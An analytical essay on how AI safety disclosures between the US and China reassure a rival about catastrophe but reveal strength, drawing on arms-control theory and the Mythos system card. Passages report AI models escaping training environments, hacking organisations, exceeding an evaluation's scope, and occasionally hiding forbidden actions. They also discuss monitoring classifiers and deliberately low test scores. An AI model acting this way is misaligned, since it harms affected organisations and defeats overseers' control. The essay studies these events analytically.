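# AI safety assurances that ease a rival's fear of catastrophe but deepen its fear of dominance

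## The two fears and what each needs to hear

A government that watches a foreign rival build advanced AI can have two fears. Fear of catastrophe is the worry that the rival will lose control of its systems, or handle them carelessly, and cause a disaster that spreads beyond its borders. Fear of dominance is the worry that the rival will stay in full control of its systems and gain a lasting advantage from them that it can use against other countries in war, spying or trade.

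Governments and AI companies try to calm these fears with assurances, which are statements, disclosures or acts meant to convince a rival that it will not be harmed. Evidence that a developer is careful with a powerful AI system often also shows how powerful the system is, so an assurance that eases the fear of catastrophe can deepen the fear of dominance. This could happen between any two competitors, but in late 2026 it mainly concerns the United States and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the two countries as the makers of the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind at the cutting edge.

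Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Before a release, a company runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network. It also runs safeguard evaluations, which test whether the protections against misuse or misbehaviour work. For example, testers may spend weeks trying to talk the model into helping with an attack that it should refuse. The company usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released alongside the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies also write risk reports, which contain much of the same information but focus on the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place.

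### One announcement, two listeners

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and that the model is well guarded.

A listener who fears catastrophe will care most about how well the model is guarded. They will want to know who tested the safeguards and how hard the testers tried to break them, whether a criminal group could steal the model, and whether the developer would notice the model acting on its own and could stop it in time. Good answers would settle much of the worry, and the listener has every reason to hope for them, because a foreign developer's ability to control its model protects everyone. The model's skill at finding flaws matters to this listener mainly as a measure of how bad a failure would be.

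A listener who fears dominance uses the same announcement to judge where it stands relative to the developer. It wants to know whether its own models can do this, how many months behind they are if not, whether the gap is growing, and whose software the model examined. The promise that the model is well guarded may not comfort this listener, because safeguards that keep out criminals do not restrain the developer or the developer's own government. They may even deepen the fear, because a model is far more useful as a weapon to an army or a spy agency if it reliably does what its owner wants than if it attacks targets of its own choosing.

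A rival that fears dominance is harder to reassure. It wants to know how far ahead the developer is, and a truthful answer may confirm its fear. It also wants to know how the model will be used. A tester can check whether a model refuses a stranger's request to write an attack, but no test of a model can show what a government will do with it in three years, possibly under a different leader. Information that eases one fear can also deepen the other. News that the developer's model is unreliable and often ignores instructions would give some comfort to a government that worries only about dominance, but would horrify one that worries about catastrophe.

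A real case resembles this example. On April 7, 2026, the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to harden their own systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. By mid-July the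 government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved US users.

Someone in Beijing who feared only catastrophe could like much of this, because a company had held back a dangerous model and given defenders a head start. Someone who feared dominance would see that a US company had a tool for finding security holes in everyone's software, that a list of partners could use it, and that the US government decided who else could.

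The same person, or at least the same government, often has both fears. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a Chinese leadership worried that US firms would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and still leave Chinese networks exposed. A government with that worry has reason to want safety talks with Washington because its networks are at risk, but also reason to suspect the talks because it could be denied the tools.

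Washington also mixes the two fears. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, said in May that the two countries should keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, which is a worry about carelessness. In November he defended a new understanding with China on human control of military AI and, in the same interview, said US labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His complaint that these models were being used in cyberattacks could mean either that Chinese developers release powerful models too freely or that hostile users are finding them effective as weapons.

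*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese expert opinion, includes a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. It also cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who argues that the harder each side looks for security in a technological lead, the less secure both may become. The natural response to a fear of dominance is to speed up, which leaves developers less time for the tests that would ease the fear of catastrophe. Cai proposes that both countries adopt shared guardrails, though not ones that the US defines alone.

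### The talks of 2026

The two governments had already met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting went badly. The US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation veered into politics and trade as a result. Later that year, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026.

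President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026 ended the freeze. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China did not say in the announcement what the dialogue would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of the need to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's focus on non-state actors.

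Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they didn't begin for about four months. On September 20 he met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, announced the new dialogue, and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July for a modest exchange between technical experts, separate from disputes over chip exports, but the dialogue began among officials who were also discussing tariffs.

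Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Earlier that week Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, even though Bessent was proposing a formal alert channel with China. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes Bessent's proposal as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not fully match. The White House then issued a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes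 that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology artificial intelligence.

In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries should work out globally applicable rules together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent gave the fullest US account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on November 10, saying it was to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) sets this beside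 Trump's comment in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Exchanging testing methods addresses the fear of catastrophe, whereas Trump's reluctance came from the fear of dominance.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item on a market-news site, reports that they agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gives no details. The next day, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That promise addresses the fear that a machine might start a war by mistake. It gives no information about whose machines are better, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. The US was still competing with China over AI, and three days before the summit its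 Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### How each side describes the other

Alongside the diplomacy, each government has kept publicly blaming the other. On September 8 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China has also accused the US of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

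A rival can hear even an appeal for caution as an accusation. In a September 12 essay, Amodei asked for slower AI development on safety grounds. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, that the US should keep restricting China's access to chips, and that pacing development globally would need China's cooperation. Beijing's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times read the essay as a plan for containment.

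Most of these charges concern dominance: theft, monopoly, suppression, the size of a lead. Charges of carelessness are less common, although laboratories in both countries have given grounds for them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. When officials talk about catastrophe, they tend to present it as a danger that criminals or runaway machines pose to both countries, and that neither country has caused. That makes it a much easier subject for a joint statement than the size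 of a lead.

Talks about safety are not free of the rivalry. In July several former US officials argued that such talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument makes sense for a sceptical audience in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it good reason to tell the American delegation as little as possible. American officials have the same reason for caution when their own experts explain how they test a model like Mythos. If both sides hold back, neither learns much about whether the other is in control of what it is building. Which assurances can lower one fear without raising the other?

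## How one disclosure changes two beliefs

A government that reads a rival developer's safety report can learn both how careful the developer is and how strong it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how far each judgment should move. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a rival government sees a 50% chance that a foreign developer is careful and a 30% chance that it has a strong lead, and treats the two as independent. The developer then publishes a detailed safety report. The rival thinks a careful developer with a strong lead would publish such a report 80% of the time, because it would have a powerful model to test and the staff to test it. It puts the figure at 20% for a careless developer with a strong lead, 30% for a careful developer without one, and 10% for a careless developer without one.

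| Kind of developer | Belief before the report | Chance of such a report | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and careful | 15% | 80% | 41.4% |
| Strong and careless | 15% | 20% | 10.3% |
| Modest and careful | 35% | 30% | 36.2% |
| Modest and careless | 35% | 10% | 12.1% |

The rival's updated beliefs, in the last column, come from multiplying each starting belief by the chance of the report, then rescaling the four results to add up to 100%. Its belief that the developer is careful rises from 50% to about 78%, and its belief that the developer has a strong lead rises from 30% to about 52%. The rival can worry less about an accident, but it now thinks a strong lead is slightly more likely than not.

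The rival's belief that the developer has a lead rises because strong developers publish more. Averaged across careful and careless developers, strong ones publish a report like this half the time and modest ones a fifth of the time, so a strong developer is two and a half times as likely to publish one. If the developer had published nothing, both beliefs would have fallen, to about 39% for care and 21% for a lead.

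Now suppose an outside tester announces only that the developer has passed a safety check. Careful developers pass 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, whether they are strong or modest. The rival's belief that the developer is careful rises to 80%, slightly higher than after the long report, and its belief that the developer has a lead stays at 30%. A disclosure avoids the trade-off when it is equally likely whether the developer is strong or modest.

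That rule is exact only if the rival sees care and strength as unrelated. If the rival thought 80% of strong developers were careful but only about 37% of modest ones were, the same verdict would raise the probability it assigns to a lead from 30% to 41%.

The verdict also has to be hard to fake. Any developer can announce that it has passed a test. If careless developers made the announcement as often as careful ones, the rival's belief that the developer is careful would stay at 50%. The details in a long report are persuasive partly because they are hard to invent. For a short verdict to be as persuasive, somebody has to check it, which usually requires looking inside. Governments have long had the same difficulty with weapons inspections.

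### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can bear

Arms races are expensive, and an agreement to stop one could leave both sides better off, yet such agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring an agreement often reveals too much. Monitoring that is open enough to show compliance may also expose information that an adversary can exploit, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. They find fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it.

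In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over the issues that divide them. One might arm itself, and the other watches. In each round, the watcher either makes an offer or ends the bargaining by taking a costly step, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to build new weapons in secret. The attempt succeeds with some probability, and success becomes known at once.

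If the attempt fails, the watcher may still detect it. The watcher has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites if the arming state is closed, but inspectors and declared data make detection more likely if the state is open. If relations then break down, though, the watcher enters the war or arms race with everything it has learned from the inspections.

Without a deal, the arming state builds weapons and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the watcher already knows about.

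The two states can agree to stop arming, without any inspections, if this condition holds:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, λ is the chance that one round's effort produces them, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the arming state stands to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms spending or conflict, and the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. The arming state loses that reward if the weapons appear, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts payoffs in the next round.

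Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is worth 5 units after discounting, the temptation to cheat is worth 3.2, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the watcher can detect at least 60% of failed attempts. No inspectors are needed if spies and satellites can detect that many on their own. If they can detect only 20%, the arming state has to let inspectors in to make up the difference.

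Inspections must also not reveal so much that the watcher would rather use the information, by attacking or racing ahead, than keep the agreement. In their model, Coe and Vaynman add what the watcher could gain by turning on an open opponent to what the arming state could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming. The sum must not exceed the total value that the two sides have to share. The watcher's gain grows as inspections reveal more, which limits how open the arming state can safely be.

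Suppose this limit lies at inspections that detect 45% of cheating. The watcher needs to detect 60% to deter the arming state from cheating, but would then learn enough to make betrayal worthwhile, so no deal is possible. If a less revealing method of inspection raised the limit to 75%, any detection rate between 60% and 75% would support a deal. A deal would also be possible if cheating were worth 2 units instead of 3.2, because the watcher would need to detect only a third of attempts, which is within the original 45% limit.

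Negotiators over a nuclear test ban faced a similar gap in early 1963, an episode that Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, offers as a lesson for people designing limits on AI. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but visiting inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley adds that the figures of three and seven reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical findings. The thresholds in a real negotiation are therefore much less firm than those in the model.

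In the model, a deal can fail because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. If inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon and however little they trusted each other. The arming state could allow enough inspection to make cheating too risky without making itself less secure. Coe and Vaynman also analyse a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other, and find that no deal exists if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either of them.

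### Battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors before the 2003 war, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War.

Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one, so the naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did without inspectors. Air forces were harder to monitor because a factory that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Inspections could have helped. The Allies had imposed them on Germany after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought they had worked. But Britain would not accept them at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared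 that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Britain was hiding a weakness, whereas the developer in the Bayesian example reveals a strength. Revealing either can be dangerous, since a rival may race harder if it learns that it is behind, or attack if it discovers a gap in the other side's defences. The rule drawn from the example therefore does not cover everything a developer might want to protect, because a disclosure could reveal which data centre is poorly guarded without changing a rival's estimate of the developer's lead.

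CIA analysts recognized the trade-off in a 1951 estimate, observing that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. They tried to work out which side would gain more "collateral" information, such as details about the quality of the other's weapons and training. They thought the United States would benefit more because Soviet society was so closed, although the Soviet Union would gain heavily from inspections of atomic research.

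In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check compliance. Moscow refused, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept inspections of their own production plants either. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, a fairly similar agreement without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites. The satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

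There are other explanations for this pair of cases. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, also point to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its long-range missiles. By the early 1970s it kept missiles in hardened silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think better satellites had little to do with this. Both accounts fit the model, because the Americans could check compliance without sending inspectors, whether satellites or the change in rockets made that possible.

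The best evidence for the theory comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, where negotiators made a deal possible by changing the inspections. The treaty banned a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States at first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Then its officials considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right, and nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets into irrelevant sites such as a breakfast-cereal factory.

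The final treaty was more selective. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages but different second stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister without revealing the missile's other details. Much like the bare verdict in the Bayesian example, the scan showed whether a missile was banned but almost nothing about how good the permitted one was. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

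Politics had changed as well as the scanner. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had come to believe that Soviet generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. President Ronald Reagan's officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers tried to interpret Reagan's declining popularity. Vaynman (2026), who counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that such moments favour arms control. Political upheaval makes each side less certain of what the other wants, and a government that had given up on its adversary may then think a deal worth the risk if monitoring is strict. On this view, the trade-off may help explain which agreements are feasible, but governments also need a reason to seek one.

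It is hard to say how much arming the trade-off has caused. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure includes any arming that would have happened anyway. They also have to judge the trade-off's severity from what officials said and wrote, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can easily object that inspectors will spy.

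Governments may also want different things from a treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that they have often sought advantage as well as stability and disarmament, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to achieve it as cheaply as possible. Their reply assumes that the rivals are willing to bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* treats this willingness as the first requirement, without which the design of inspections doesn't matter.

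### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where and how it is deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from civilian to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

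They apply the scales to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites. Best prospects for a deal. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Deals possible with spying or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Deals possible with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites from 1970. Almost no deals. |

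Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The one agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they improved. In 1967 governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without arranging inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, but they failed to reach an agreement. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration later judged that inspections would reveal too much about other military and civilian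 uses of space.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few other uses, and governments keep it largely separate from the rest of their armed forces and economies. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from civilian reactors, but they did not raise concerns about the country's security beyond the nuclear programme.

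These ratings describe only how hard a deal is to design, and governments may not want even one that is easy to design. Long-range missiles are in the most favourable corner of the table, but *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that New START, the last binding agreement on transparency between American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026.

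Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI to anyone who cannot examine the system's inner workings. Armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that governments will be reluctant to allow such an examination. This is a forecast, though, and AI is not one of their 24 cases. It might not have qualified, because they excluded technologies that only improve or support other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

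AI's place on the two scales also depends on which part of it inspectors want to see. A finished frontier model scores badly on both. Claude Mythos found flaws for defenders, but the same ability would work just as well for attackers, and dozens of organisations were using the model on their own systems.

Model training is easier to observe. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places the computing clusters used for training between missile silos and biotechnology. They contain thousands of advanced chips and need large amounts of power and cooling, which makes them visible. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a single training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

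*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control, but argues that a project to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would score well on both scales. The project would need the largest data centres, and no economy could yet depend on a system that did not exist. Governments could also keep its training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman admit that the case would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. The case also assumes that the project would be separate from ordinary business. If a company trained such a system alongside its commercial models, inspectors could find many other secrets.

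AI is also changing the tools of inspection. SIPRI's 1985 chapter *The technology of verification* observes that arms control verification uses the same instruments as intelligence gathering. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier. Daley applies the point to AI, arguing that software that can spot an undeclared training run in a set of computing records may also reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. This is collateral inference, meaning what an observer learns from a disclosure beyond the claim it was meant to support. The risk can grow because a rival can store the records and analyse them again later with better software. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have filterability, so that a government can check a compliance claim separately from the secrets around it.

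For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military operations is such a rule. Neither country has to open its models to the other, but each might discover a violation only after an operation had begun.

### Proving restraint and proving safety

Coe and Vaynman's model of compliance with arms limits partly applies to AI safety. A rival still needs enough evidence to be reassured, the developer can still reveal only so much without too much risk to itself, and a narrower test can still satisfy both conditions. But proving safety differs from proving restraint, and most of the differences make safety harder to prove.

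Arms treaty inspectors try to find out something the state already knows, which is whether it is cheating, but an AI developer may not know whether it can control its own model. A foreign inspector with full access to OpenAI's files might have found nothing alarming in them the week before the company's models broke out of their training environment in July 2026. To predict the escape, the inspector would have had to test the models better than OpenAI had.

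The temptation to cheat is different too. A state that secretly builds missiles hopes to gain from them, but no developer gains from losing control of its model. A careless developer can gain time, because thorough testing delays a release. An inspector would therefore look for rushed work and skipped tests, which are harder to define in a treaty than a missile of a certain size.

Evidence of safety is also harder to separate from evidence of strength for AI than it was for missiles. The scanner at the Soviet factory worked because it could tell the banned missile from the permitted one by a measurement that revealed little else. Such a measurement is harder to find for a frontier model. To judge whether the model's safeguards are good enough, a tester needs to know what the model could do if they failed, which is what a rival who fears dominance most wants to find out. The tester could keep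 this information private and publish only a verdict, but the rival would then have to trust the tester.

Finally, the states in the model open themselves to inspection as part of a bargain, and the arming state stays closed without one. AI companies in the United States publish system cards without a bargain with China, because they have customers, regulators and the public to satisfy. Chinese officials can read them without giving anything in return.

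## What published evaluation results tell a rival

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, is free for Chinese officials to read. The company released the nearly 250-page card on April 7, the day it announced the model. Anthropic has built stronger models since, but this was the first it described in a system card without making the model generally available. The card contains scores on dangerous abilities, accounts of the safeguards, findings about how the model behaves, and a decision about who may use it. A rival can learn something about both care and strength from each of these, though in very different proportions.

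### Inside the Mythos system card

Capability scores reveal the most to a rival. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks that each require a model to reproduce a known software flaw from a rough description. The model succeeded on 83% of them, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. Because the tasks are public, a Chinese laboratory can run its own model on them and measure the gap. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges Anthropic used. A rival can learn from that perfect score only that the test is too easy to show how capable the model is.

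Anthropic therefore built harder tests from real software. One gave the model 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, and asked it to turn one into a working attack. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had done this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, although almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Outside testers also had the model attack simulated company networks. It completed one attack that would take a human expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done.

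These results show a rival that fears catastrophe that Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company could misuse them. That rival needs to know that the tests were hard and which danger thresholds the model crossed, but it has little need for the exact figures. A rival that fears dominance cares most about those figures. It might also find some comfort in the results, because the simulated networks had weak security and no defenders, so the model's success against them is little evidence that it could break into a guarded power grid.

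Accounts of safeguards reveal much less about the size of a lead than evaluation results do. Anthropic describes its classifiers, automated filters that flag possible misuse. They cover three groups of cyber activity: work that is almost never innocent, such as developing a computer worm; riskier work with some honest uses, such as building an attack on a flaw; and common work, such as searching for flaws. This tells a rival what the company is trying to catch, and also that for Mythos Preview the classifiers only monitored activity. Anthropic chose not to block anything so that trusted defenders could work freely. For some of its tests, the company also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without safeguards against harmful requests. Both choices make sense for a careful developer, but they also confirm to someone in Beijing that the owner can switch off the safeguards.

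Details like these can also make the results less reassuring. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion risk report, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

The alignment findings, which concern whether the model does what its developer wants, are harder to classify. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure. It also reports that its models on rare occasions did things they were clearly not allowed to do, and even more rarely seemed to hide it. The company admits that late in its testing it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. These admissions are good evidence of care, because a careless developer would probably not have looked for such problems and would have had good reason to keep quiet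 about them.

These results may not reassure a rival. In the same document, Anthropic warns that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems, and says it is alarming that the world is heading towards superhuman AI without stronger protections across the industry. A foreign official who read that passage could come to trust Anthropic more but also be more afraid of AI. An official who worries mainly about dominance would notice that the model nearly always does what its owner wants.

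The decision to restrict release is strong evidence that Anthropic is careful and that its model is strong. Anthropic notes that its own safety policy did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back, so it gave up sales by choice. A careless company would be unlikely to do that, and so would a company with a mediocre model, since it would lose customers for nothing. Outside testing later made it hard to dismiss the decision as a marketing stunt.

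### Too weak, or well guarded

Anthropic does not argue that Mythos Preview is safe in general. It takes one danger at a time and gives different grounds for each.

| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic risk very low but not negligible | Well guarded: classifiers screen requests |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic risk low, with substantial uncertainty | Too weak: poor scientific judgment |
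| Greatly faster AI research | Model does not cross the danger line | Too weak: cannot replace researchers |
| Model acting against its developer's wishes | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models | Well behaved, with monitoring |
| Cyberattacks | Model not safe to release widely | Well guarded: vetted partners only, with monitoring |

An argument that a model is too weak can calm a rival's fears of both catastrophe and dominance. Anthropic tested how much Mythos Preview could help someone invent a biological weapon by asking biology PhD graduates to plan a catastrophic scenario with its help. None of them produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Lacking this ability makes the model less dangerous in a criminal's hands and less valuable in a government's, and nobody has to trust the developer's safeguards or intentions.

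Evidence that a model is too weak to design a new weapon only partly reassures a rival. Fear of dominance depends on the gap between the two sides, and the model may still be a year ahead of anything the rival has. The rival also has to believe the result, and a low score is easy to produce, either on purpose or by not trying very hard. Anthropic tried to rule this out in its automated biology tests by running several versions of the model, including the one without safeguards, and reporting the highest score. But that score also shows the rival how close the model came to the capability being tested.

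Anthropic's argument about AI research shows how evidence of a model's limits can also reveal its developer's strength. The company concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet drive a dangerous feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. But it also published a chart that combines many tests into one score for each of its leading models, and the line bends upward at Mythos Preview. The company's rate of progress had risen 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on where one divides the line. Judging the chart by eye, one can see about half a year of progress at the old rate in the two months since Opus 4.6.

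Anthropic then had to explain why this jump was not the start of the loop. It said that human researchers were behind the gains it could identify, but that the details were too sensitive to publish. It gave outside reviewers more detail, much as it would in November with METR, an independent evaluator whose assessment it published only with heavy redactions. It also reported that technical staff felt roughly four times as productive with the model, but estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress. The argument was meant to show that the model fell short. It could ease fears of runaway AI, but a reader worried about the race would also learn from it that Anthropic was speeding up and had found something worth hiding.

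When a developer argues that a dangerous model is well guarded, the same argument can ease a rival's fear of catastrophe and deepen its fear of dominance. Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos Preview was too weak to help with known biological weapons, so it relied on filters, access controls and protection against theft. Such safeguards reassure a rival only if the model would be dangerous without them, so the developer has to establish the danger first. Because a weak developer cannot do this, the rule in the Bayesian example implies that hearing the argument should always raise a rival's estimate of the developer's strength.

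Developers are likely to need the second argument more often as their models improve. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about AI research for Mythos Preview than for any earlier model, and Mythos Preview had already passed most of the tests the company once used to show that its models fell short. If that continues, safety documents will less often reassure both listeners, even if developers become more careful.

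### How the model reached Beijing's attention

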